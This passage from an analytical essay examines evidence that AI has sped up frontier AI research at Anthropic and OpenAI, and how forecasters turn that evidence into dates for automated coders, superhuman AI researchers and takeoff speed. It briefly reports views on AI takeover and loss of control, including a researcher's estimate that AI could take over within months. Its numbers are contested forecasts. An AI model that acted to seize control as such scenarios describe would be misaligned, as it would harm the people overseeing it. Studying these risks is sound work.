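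Two of the unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which dprkay notes is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. The evidence for a lasting change therefore seems to depend mostly on the final version of Model 3 and on Model 4, which dprkay assumes belongs to the larger Mythos family because it scores so well.

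Mixing model sizes also complicates the chart. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent trend steepened to 34.8 points a year, while the line for Mythos models rose by only 27 to 29 points a year. If both trends continued, the lines would soon cross. The smaller models may have been catching up by learning from the larger models' outputs. If so, their progress should slow once they catch up.

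dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. That fits the data, but so do several simpler accounts, and dprkay grants that the pattern could be noise.

### Was it the reinforcement learning speed-up, arriving late?

METR's critics mostly accept that Anthropic sped up but disagree about why. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied to the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, with an explanation that doesn't depend on AI having sped up the work. Progress at the industry's frontier roughly doubled in pace in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. According to nostalgebraist, this was an acceleration at OpenAI, which was then in the lead. The pace of progress in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

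On this account, large-scale reinforcement learning gave both labs the same boost, but Anthropic got it about a year after OpenAI. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either lab sped up, so after its own speed-up it overtook OpenAI and became the leading lab. nostalgebraist says the late-2025 change is visible in the ordinary ECI, without internal models or Anthropic's private benchmarks. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents then were too weak.

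Kaplan's December reply to OpenAI includes AECI scores for both companies' models, and these support the first half of the explanation. OpenAI's models gained 24 points a year from GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, while Anthropic's gained 15 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. We would also expect METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers if Anthropic was partly catching up with a pace OpenAI had already reached.

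The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model, and Anthropic released it about eight months before the slope changed. The explanation therefore requires that Anthropic began this kind of training early in 2025 but did not do it at large scale until the autumn. That is possible, but outsiders can't check it because they have no figures for Anthropic's RL compute.

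According to Bot Mutiny, METR confidently rules out one explanation that doesn't involve AI, namely that Anthropic began to increase its training compute faster than before. METR's staff had seen internal data on training compute in each domain, so the statement deserves weight. But it doesn't answer nostalgebraist, because a lab can scale up RL very quickly without increasing its total compute any faster than before.

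Suppose a lab's training compute grows fourfold in a year, from 100 units to 400, as it did the year before. If RL's share rises from 2% to 30%, RL compute grows sixtyfold, from 2 units to 120, while pre-training compute still grows from 98 to 280. Progress could speed up sharply even though total compute is growing at the same rate as before. Better RL methods could have the same effect even if RL's share also stayed the same.

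METR should have been able to see such a shift in its compute data, and may have allowed for one when it put AI's share at 80%. The public can't tell whether it did, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for that estimate. At least one Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation that appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Publishing RL's share of training compute for each year since 2024 would largely settle the question, and would reveal much less than publishing a training recipe.

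The two explanations can both be partly right. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has greatly increased the research labour available but also attributes some of the speed-up to RL. METR says that other factors mattered most in late 2025 and that AI matters most now, which is consistent with an RL boost that AI assistance later replaced. In that case, nostalgebraist would be right about why the slope changed, and METR would be right about what has kept the pace up since.

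### Should OpenAI have sped up too?

Grendel1209 argues that if AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, it should have had a similar effect at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. But OpenAI's November data show that experiments per researcher have levelled off there. Grendel1209 concludes that these data are evidence against METR's estimate, unless the two companies are automating research in very different ways.

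The ECI supports the objection better than the number of experiments, which is a poor measure of progress. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's ECI scores rose at a roughly constant rate after 2024, with no second acceleration in 2026. If AI had doubled the rate of progress, the scores should have shown it, though a few noisy scores could easily hide an increase of 30% or 40%.

OpenAI's pre-training loss, by contrast, suggests a large acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR fitted two joined lines to the figures OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

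That doesn't show that OpenAI's research had become seven times as productive, or even twice. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then fixed this. Greg Brockman described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI therefore had time to apply its accumulated research and then use its spare compute for one or more larger, possibly overlapping runs.

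gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not as established fact, and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits what OpenAI has disclosed about the record number of chips used for GPT-6 Astra. A delayed increase in scale could explain most of the fall in loss without any help from AI, so the loss data neither confirm METR's estimate for Anthropic nor rescue it from Grendel1209's objection. The absence of a clear second acceleration in OpenAI's ECI scores remains the best public reason to think that 80% is too high.

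### Who was surprised

Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the labs had been describing a similar acceleration. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its document for Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's April chart for Mythos Preview had already implied a ratio close to 1.9 if the trend broke at Opus 4.5, but outsiders had good reason to distrust a result that depended so heavily on one model. METR then showed that later models, including unreleased ones, had stayed near the faster trend.

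Greenblatt's April estimate of 1.15 to 1.2 covered only AI's contribution, so it should be compared with METR's implied figure of about 1.8, not the full doubling, though the gap is still large. He may have underestimated how useful AI was or how quickly its usefulness would grow, or METR may have credited AI with gains that came from RL. At the bottom of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3 with 80% due to AI gives 1.24, which is within the range Greenblatt expected.

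Cotra considered the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Davidson wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. Several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, moved their dates earlier, partly in response to METR's judgement about evidence they had not seen themselves.

### Proposals for wider disclosure

METR has published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of frontier AI. Six weeks before the Anthropic assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers' verdicts are not enough. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to prove false, yet much of the policy debate assumes that outside evaluators can verify labs' safety commitments. She thinks researchers need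 to see the evidence itself before they can develop standards for judging it.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* goes much further. It proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI under "total research transparency", which Cotra (2026) discusses in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and anyone could run the same experiments. This would give Anthropic's rivals the information it redacted from METR's report. Anthropic's objection would be much weaker under such a deal, because the two governments could agree to ban dangerous uses of what everyone had learned, but it would apply fully if only one company disclosed its methods.

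Congress could subpoena Anthropic without a treaty or the company's consent. The journalist Kelsey Piper has called for this, and Mowshowitz supports the idea, arguing that legislators should see the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. If Congress kept the material confidential, it could examine the reasons for the 80% estimate without revealing Anthropic's methods to other developers. Outside forecasters would then have a second group's judgement to rely on, but they still wouldn't have the data.

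## Turning the evidence into a date

To predict when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster needs to estimate how much better AI must become and how fast it is improving. The AI Futures Project has done this in the most detail. It published a new model in December 2025 and revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, each time moving the dates earlier.

### From research inputs to a milestone

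The AI Futures Model simulates a leading lab as a loop:

1. It projects the lab's staff and computing power, allowing for slower growth as chips, money and recruits run short.
2. It adds the work of AI coding agents to that of human programmers, then combines the total with experiment compute and research taste to get the lab's research effort.
3. It converts research effort into better algorithms, with each improvement harder to find than the last.
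4. It multiplies the efficiency of the algorithms by training compute to get effective compute.
5. It uses effective compute to set how good AI is at coding and research taste, which changes the research effort in step 2.

The Automated Coder (AC) arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level. In the December version, forecasters set that level using METR's time horizons. Suppose AI's 80% horizon is two hours and an AC needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months at today's rate of progress, ten doublings would take 40 months at that rate. If effective compute now grows tenfold a year, it would grow about 2,150-fold in those 40 months, so an AC requires about 2,150 times today's effective compute. The model then calculates when the lab will reach that level. If AI doubled the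 rate of progress from the start, the lab would reach it in 20 months.

The forecasters run the model many times with different parameter values, which gives a range of dates. Data support some of the values, and the rest are guesses.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had become dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an AC would have and forecasters disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, coding uplift and revenue.

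### The uplift formula

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to programmers' speed, so uplift minus 1 is the part that AI adds. If that part doubles at a steady rate, then

time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a coding uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028.

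The estimate of present uplift has a large effect. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two values.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 adds about 2.3 doublings, or almost a year, because AI's contribution is one-fifth as large. The 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's follow-up to its trial with software developers. METR thinks both values are too low because of who took part. The 4 comes from Anthropic's poll about Claude Mythos Preview and is probably too high.

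The required uplift matters much less. The full model's median is 32, but Kokotajlo used 20 because the model leaves out the option of using AI for coding tasks that people do more efficiently. Using 32 would move the forecast date for the AC only three and a half months later. This low sensitivity to the required uplift is the formula's main advantage over time horizons.

The doubling time is harder to estimate. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part that AI added therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and the AI Futures Project gets about 3.5 months after correcting for this. But the surveys are not quite comparable, because 1.25 was the median answer among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and 4 was a geometric mean from a broader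 poll. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to his co-author Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the AC would arrive in November 2027.

Surveys can give the right doubling time even if employees exaggerate. If they always report three times the true added part (the amount above 1), a reported rise from 1.25 to 4 is a true rise from about 1.08 to 2. The added part grows twelvefold in both cases. Exaggeration affects the doubling time only if the degree of exaggeration changes, which it might if enthusiasm for AI inside the company grows.

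The full model usually gives an earlier date than the formula. As AI takes over the last coding tasks that people do better, each doubling of the added part takes less time, and faster research speeds up everything else. Lifland and colleagues published these forecasts for the AC in August, after using their judgement to adjust the model's results.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
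|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters worked with the same model and the same evidence, yet their medians are more than two years apart and their 90% dates are 40 years apart. The forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or labs.

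Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. But he chose the parameters for all three methods, and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three separate groups had each used a different method.

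### Revenue as a measure of capability

Revenue is public, or soon will be, and doesn't depend on benchmark scores or employees' opinions. Unlike Epoch AI's figures for compute spending, which measure what labs put into their models, revenue measures what customers think the results are worth. It also pays for more compute. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Companies pay for AI only if it does something useful for them, and competition from cheap open-weight models makes it hard for labs to charge more than their models are worth.

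Todd calculated in the spring of 2026 that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If OpenAI started at $20 billion a year and grew 3.5-fold annually, while Anthropic started at $10 billion and grew tenfold, their combined revenue would grow 5.7-fold in the first year and 7.3-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate had changed.

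The changing mix doesn't explain all of the eightfold rate. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annual rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could last, because Anthropic would not have enough compute to serve so many customers. He suggested watching whether Anthropic's growth stayed near tenfold or fell towards OpenAI's rate.

The AI Futures Project relates revenue to capability instead of to time. It finds that the leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It extends this relation and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC. In a hypothetical example, a company whose revenue grows sixfold a year would take 1.9 years to reach 30 times its present revenue and 3.2 years to reach 300 times. Nobody has a good way to choose between 30 and 300, so the method has the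 same weakness as time horizons.

Revenue can also grow for reasons that have little to do with better models. A lab can give customers a larger share of its chips or raise its margins. It can also lose revenue by keeping its best model for its own research, as a lab close to takeoff might. The AI Futures Project expected growth to slow and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold. Revenue is a useful check on whether benchmark gains are real, but a poor guide to when AI will automate a lab's own research.

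### The November 2026 update

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replaced the August forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The new forecasts shifted the focus to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which must automate coding and match the best human researchers' taste. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a SAR before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless labs or governments deliberately slowed development.

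They used several methods.

| Method | Date for a SAR | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extending research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | AECI scores and guesses about taste |
| Extending labour uplift | mid-2028 | Anthropic staff's own reports |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 | Anthropic's published chart |
| Extending uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | capability scores, with staff reports for the December date |
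| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 | assumes that better software alone can lead to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | METR's estimate of AI's contribution |

The forecasters extrapolate AI's research taste by measuring it in standard deviations of skill among human researchers. In August, their median estimates of its improvement ranged from 2.3 to 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the normal pace. Suppose AI matched the median researcher in September 2026 and the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, or about one in 740. AI would then match the best researcher in just over six months at Kokotajlo's rate of 3 standard deviations a year and METR's pace of 1.9 times normal. At Lifland's rate of 2.3, it would take about eight months. Starting one standard deviation below the median would add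 about two months at Kokotajlo's rate.

This method assumes no further acceleration, so its early date comes mainly from the fast recent pace. The August model put current progress at 15 ECI points a year, about half METR's figure for Anthropic since October 2025. The method's weak point is the starting level of taste. According to Halstead, preliminary tests by P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which suggests that AI's taste is lower on work that is hard to check.

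The labour method extrapolates employees' estimates of how much faster they work. Those estimates roughly tripled in seven months, from about 4x in Anthropic's March poll to 12x in October, though the question was asked differently in each poll. If employees had always overstated their speedup threefold, the date would be about seven months later at that growth rate. Lifland and colleagues think assuming steady exponential growth is probably too cautious, but employees' estimates may be too optimistic.

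The date implied by Anthropic's automation index depends heavily on the curve fitted to it. The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% in February to 26% in August. If it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-curve through those two points, it reaches 99% in June 2027. The published forecast of late 2027 is between these dates. But even 100% might not mean that a SAR exists, because people would still supervise the work and a SAR needs no human researchers.

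The ECI method uses the factor by which each extra point of capability multiplies uplift. Over 15 points, a factor of 1.05 doubles uplift and a factor of 1.08 more than triples it. Lifland and colleagues argue that this factor has been growing, and they extend its growth in a straight line. They get December 2027 if they accept employees' reports of past uplift. They get July 2027 if they instead assume that AI barely sped up research a year earlier, because the factor must then have grown faster.

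### How much depends on evidence nobody can see

The filtered model gives the earliest date and depends most on METR's redacted evidence. METR's 1.9-fold pace, with about 80% of the increase due to AI, implies that AI speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Under Redwood Research's formula, a speed-up that large would require a labour uplift of about 3.7.

Lifland and colleagues ran the existing model and kept only the simulations that matched this figure in November 2026. In the typical simulation they kept, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which explains why a SAR followed so soon. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because in the simulations that matched only the November figure, the speed-up had typically been lower in May and grown faster.

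The filter assumes METR's figure is correct. But even with Kokotajlo's aggressive parameters, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A surprise that large can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. If METR would report such a figure 80% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, a forecaster who started at 4% should move to 25%. If METR would report it only 2% of the time when it was false, the forecaster should move to about 63%.

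Readers can't judge how likely such a mistake is, because the public version of METR's assessment leaves out supporting evidence (凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026). The methods based on automation levels and staff reports don't depend on METR's guess of 80%, but they rely on Anthropic's own figures. The research-taste method requires only the overall pace, but the forecasters also used the filtered model to decide which parameter values were plausible for this method.

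Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers another explanation for part of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, and a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Under Redwood's formula, twice the expected experiment compute would alone make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. The labour uplift needed to explain a 1.9-fold pace would then fall from about 4.7 to 2.7. An uplift of 2.7 alone speeds up progress about 1.5-fold, so filtering the model to 1.7 would be too aggressive.

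Tadepalli's earlier explainer, which largely supported METR's findings, used a labour uplift of 7. He now finds that number implausible because it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than give up its best AI models, and he doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will acquire every kind of research taste at the same rate. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the model to separate two kinds: judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at large scale, which a lab can check, and judging whether a better score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. In the adapted model, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives in June 2027 if both improve by 3 standard deviations a year, but in February 2029 if the second improves by only 0.5. The 0.5 is an assumption, but the 20-month gap shows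 that the forecast date depends heavily on how fast AI improves at a skill that nobody measures well.

### How earlier forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project's best-known forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

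In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. By July, further data had raised the estimate to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

Stretching the scenario's timeline to match the actual pace of progress gives a date. In the scenario, full coding automation comes about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 21/0.65, or about 32 months, and arrive in late 2027. It would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. These dates assume that the pace stays constant relative to the scenario, although Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

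The overall grade combines very different results:

- **SWE-bench Verified** was far behind. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%.
- **OpenAI's revenue** was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.
- **METR's 80% time horizon** was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve the authors had published, which contained an error.

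AI's uplift to research, the measure that matters most for takeoff, did worst. The newsletter Second Thoughts published the criticism that this uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. The graders' side replied that lab revenue had since passed the prediction. In November, the AI Futures Project judged from METR's report that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Research may have sped up that much in nine months, but some of the difference probably came from a change in who was measuring it and how.

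The forecasters' own dates have moved both later and earlier. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, mainly because of a change in the modelling rather than new evidence. The forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. The dates then moved earlier in every update. The table shows median dates for the AC.

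| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project attributed the April change to faster growth in time horizons, strong new models and the growing use of coding agents. The November change was much larger for Lifland. A SAR must also pass the AC's coding test, so expecting a SAR in 2027 meant expecting an AC by then too. That was at least two years earlier than the AC date he had given less than three months before.

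If METR is right about AI's contribution, the December 2025 revision was a mistake because it changed an assumption that had been roughly right. If METR is wrong, the November revision may be the mistake. Either way, the dates have been sensitive to a quantity that outsiders could hardly measure.

Older forecasts failed for a similar reason. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to match the human brain and got a median date of 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040. A comment on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective which found that both had predicted spending and chip prices well but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Algorithmic efficiency had grown by 200% a year rather than the predicted 30%, which compounds over five years to a factor of 243 instead of 3.7.

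### Other forecasters

In November, many other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to "'I was seriously wrong'" (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

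Todd had written in the spring that existing trends would probably lead to an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that an acceleration could shorten that to one to two. The November forecasts are close to his faster case.

Tadepalli remains sceptical of superintelligence in 2027. He argues that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, while people with longer timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to AI that beats experts in every field. He also notes that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in public models even though many people thought its internal models were weaker. If AI's help with research were decisive, the labs with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead.

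Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median had been 2060 in a survey a year earlier. The 2023 respondents expected full automation of labour only in 2116, which shows how much the forecasts depend on the wording of the question. Their survey predates reasoning models and useful coding agents. On the forecasting site Metaculus, by contrast, the expected wait for general AI has fallen from about 50 years to about five.

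### What the methods lack

Sarma and colleagues' main criticism is that forecasters can't check their calibration on advanced AI, because none of their forecasts of it have resolved. A weather forecaster who says "70%" hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. No SAR exists yet, so AI forecasters can test themselves only on intermediate results such as benchmark scores and revenue. Accuracy on those may not carry over to predicting when a SAR will arrive, as the grades for *AI 2027* suggest.

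The review also finds that nobody has independently validated the influential models. The pseudonymous physicist titotal similarly complained that the original *AI 2027* model had neither a strong theoretical basis nor a good fit to past data. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that the forecasters never asked anyone to trust the model completely and used other evidence themselves. That is a fair defence of their judgement, but using other evidence this way makes the forecasts harder to test, because a critic can check a formula more easily than an intuitive adjustment.

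Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to prepare for several scenarios instead of planning around one date. They suggest agreeing in advance on signs that would require revising the plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. At its recent pace, Anthropic's automation index would pass 50% in early 2027. That is also when the filtered model gives even odds of a SAR, so forecasters could soon have their first real test, provided that the labs publish the results.

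## Turning the evidence into a speed

A trend can show roughly when AI will take over AI research, but it reveals little about how fast research will go afterwards. Until recently, people did almost all the work, so a better model did little to help build the next one. Once AI does the research, progress depends on whether AI gets better at finding new ideas faster than the ideas get harder to find.

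Most models of takeoff speed focus on software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why in *Takeoff Forecast*, the part of the *AI 2027* project on speed. A lab can use a better algorithm almost at once, while better chips take a long time to manufacture in quantity. The main question is therefore whether software improvements alone could keep progress accelerating with about the same stock of chips.

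### Returns to software research

The parameter r measures returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If researchers have put in 10 units of effort so far and r is 2, the next 10 units make software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, they make it 1.4 times as efficient.

Write S for software efficiency and E for all the research effort to date. Then

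S ∝ E^r

so doubling S means multiplying E by 2^(1/r), and each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers. The lab then supplies effort twice as fast, and each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and progress is steady. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

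| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 years | 27 years | about 550 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 3 weeks | 26 months | 29 months |
| 2 | 8 days | 20 months | 20 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Effective compute grew that much in about two years, based on Ho and colleagues' estimates of algorithmic progress and Epoch AI's estimates of compute growth. Nobody knows how many doublings separate a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) from superintelligence. That number hardly matters if r stays above 1, because the first few doublings take most of the time, but it matters a great deal if r is below 1. r must eventually fall, since no algorithm can be infinitely efficient, so a takeoff could start fast and then stall.

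Every figure in the table also scales with the length of the first doubling. At r = 0.7, a lab whose first doubling took one month would complete five doublings in ten months before slowing down. A value of r below 1 therefore rules out lasting acceleration but not a sudden burst of progress.

### Estimating r from past progress

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate r:

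r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

The estimate of r depends on what counts as an input, which is hard to decide. Suppose a lab's algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, while its research staff grows 1.5-fold and its compute for experiments grows fourfold. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency gain by the logarithm of the input growth gives an r of 2.7 if only staff count, and 0.8 if only compute counts. Combining the two inputs with Redwood Research's exponents gives 1.3. An outsider who knew the efficiency gain exactly could still get an r above or below 1, and labs rarely publish any of the three numbers.

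The published estimates don't settle whether r is above or below 1. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a forum post, cites a statistical study of several kinds of software. The study's 90% intervals for r include 1 in every field except SAT solvers, which are programs for solving logic problems. The study also doesn't fully correct for the fact that fast progress in a field can attract more researchers, so a link between effort and progress doesn't show how much the effort achieved.

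Other estimates rely more on judgement. Davidson's best guess in 2022 was that r would be 2 when AI fully automated AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland got 4 or 2.3, depending on how long human researchers would take to get from an AI as good as a lab's median researcher to one as good as its best. In the first case, they assumed that the median-level AI would take 10 years and the better one 5 more, which raises cumulative effort by half, or 0.58 doublings. From a small survey, they estimated that the better AI would speed up progress about five times as much, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives 4. If the second stage takes 10 years, cumulative effort doubles once, so r is 2.3.

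These values are not strictly comparable with estimates based on efficiency, because Kokotajlo and Lifland count doublings in the value of the AI's work, which depends on how good its ideas are as well as how efficiently it runs. They say they get higher values than Davidson partly because they give more weight to improvements in quality.

Past growth in training compute may also have inflated estimates of r. Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab that discovers such a design and then builds much larger models will credit the algorithm with a gain that partly depends on the extra compute. That extra compute wouldn't be available during a takeoff driven by software alone.

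Davidson uses another invented example to show how labs could correct for this. A lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the lab used the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones could match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. Using this figure reduces the estimate of r by about a quarter. Davidson considers the bias small in practice, because he thinks labs measure their algorithms every few months, and compute grows less in that time. Even a modest correction could matter near the threshold, though, since reducing r from 1.2 to 0.91 would lengthen the ten doublings from about three years to almost seven.

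### What the recent acceleration adds

Anthropic's progress in 2026 is the first case in which AI may have supplied enough research labour to test the feedback loop. In his response to METR's report, Davidson breaks the loop into three links:

1. A higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a lab more research labour.
2. More labour gives it more total research effort, depending on how much compute holds it back.
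3. More research effort raises the ECI score further.

Davidson now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed, because labour seems to have grown very quickly while ECI rose by about two years' worth of normal progress. He slightly raised his estimate of the link from effort to capability, since some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier. He hardly changed his view of the link from labour to effort. He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

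Readers who doubt that AI caused the acceleration still have to explain it. Davidson points out that if AI added less labour than METR thinks (the first link), each unit of effort must have achieved more (the third link), unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster.

Cotra argues that AI's help must keep growing just to sustain a faster pace of progress. If Anthropic stays at double speed for another year without a matching surge in compute, that would therefore be evidence of a strengthening loop, even if its progress did not accelerate further. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds instead, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

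### From jobs automated to research multipliers

Davidson's compute-centric framework of 2023 was an influential early attempt to estimate takeoff speed from these ideas. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson divided AI research on software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. If that gap were 10,000-fold, for example, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, crossing it would take four years, though automation along the way would shorten this. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives the main result as about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

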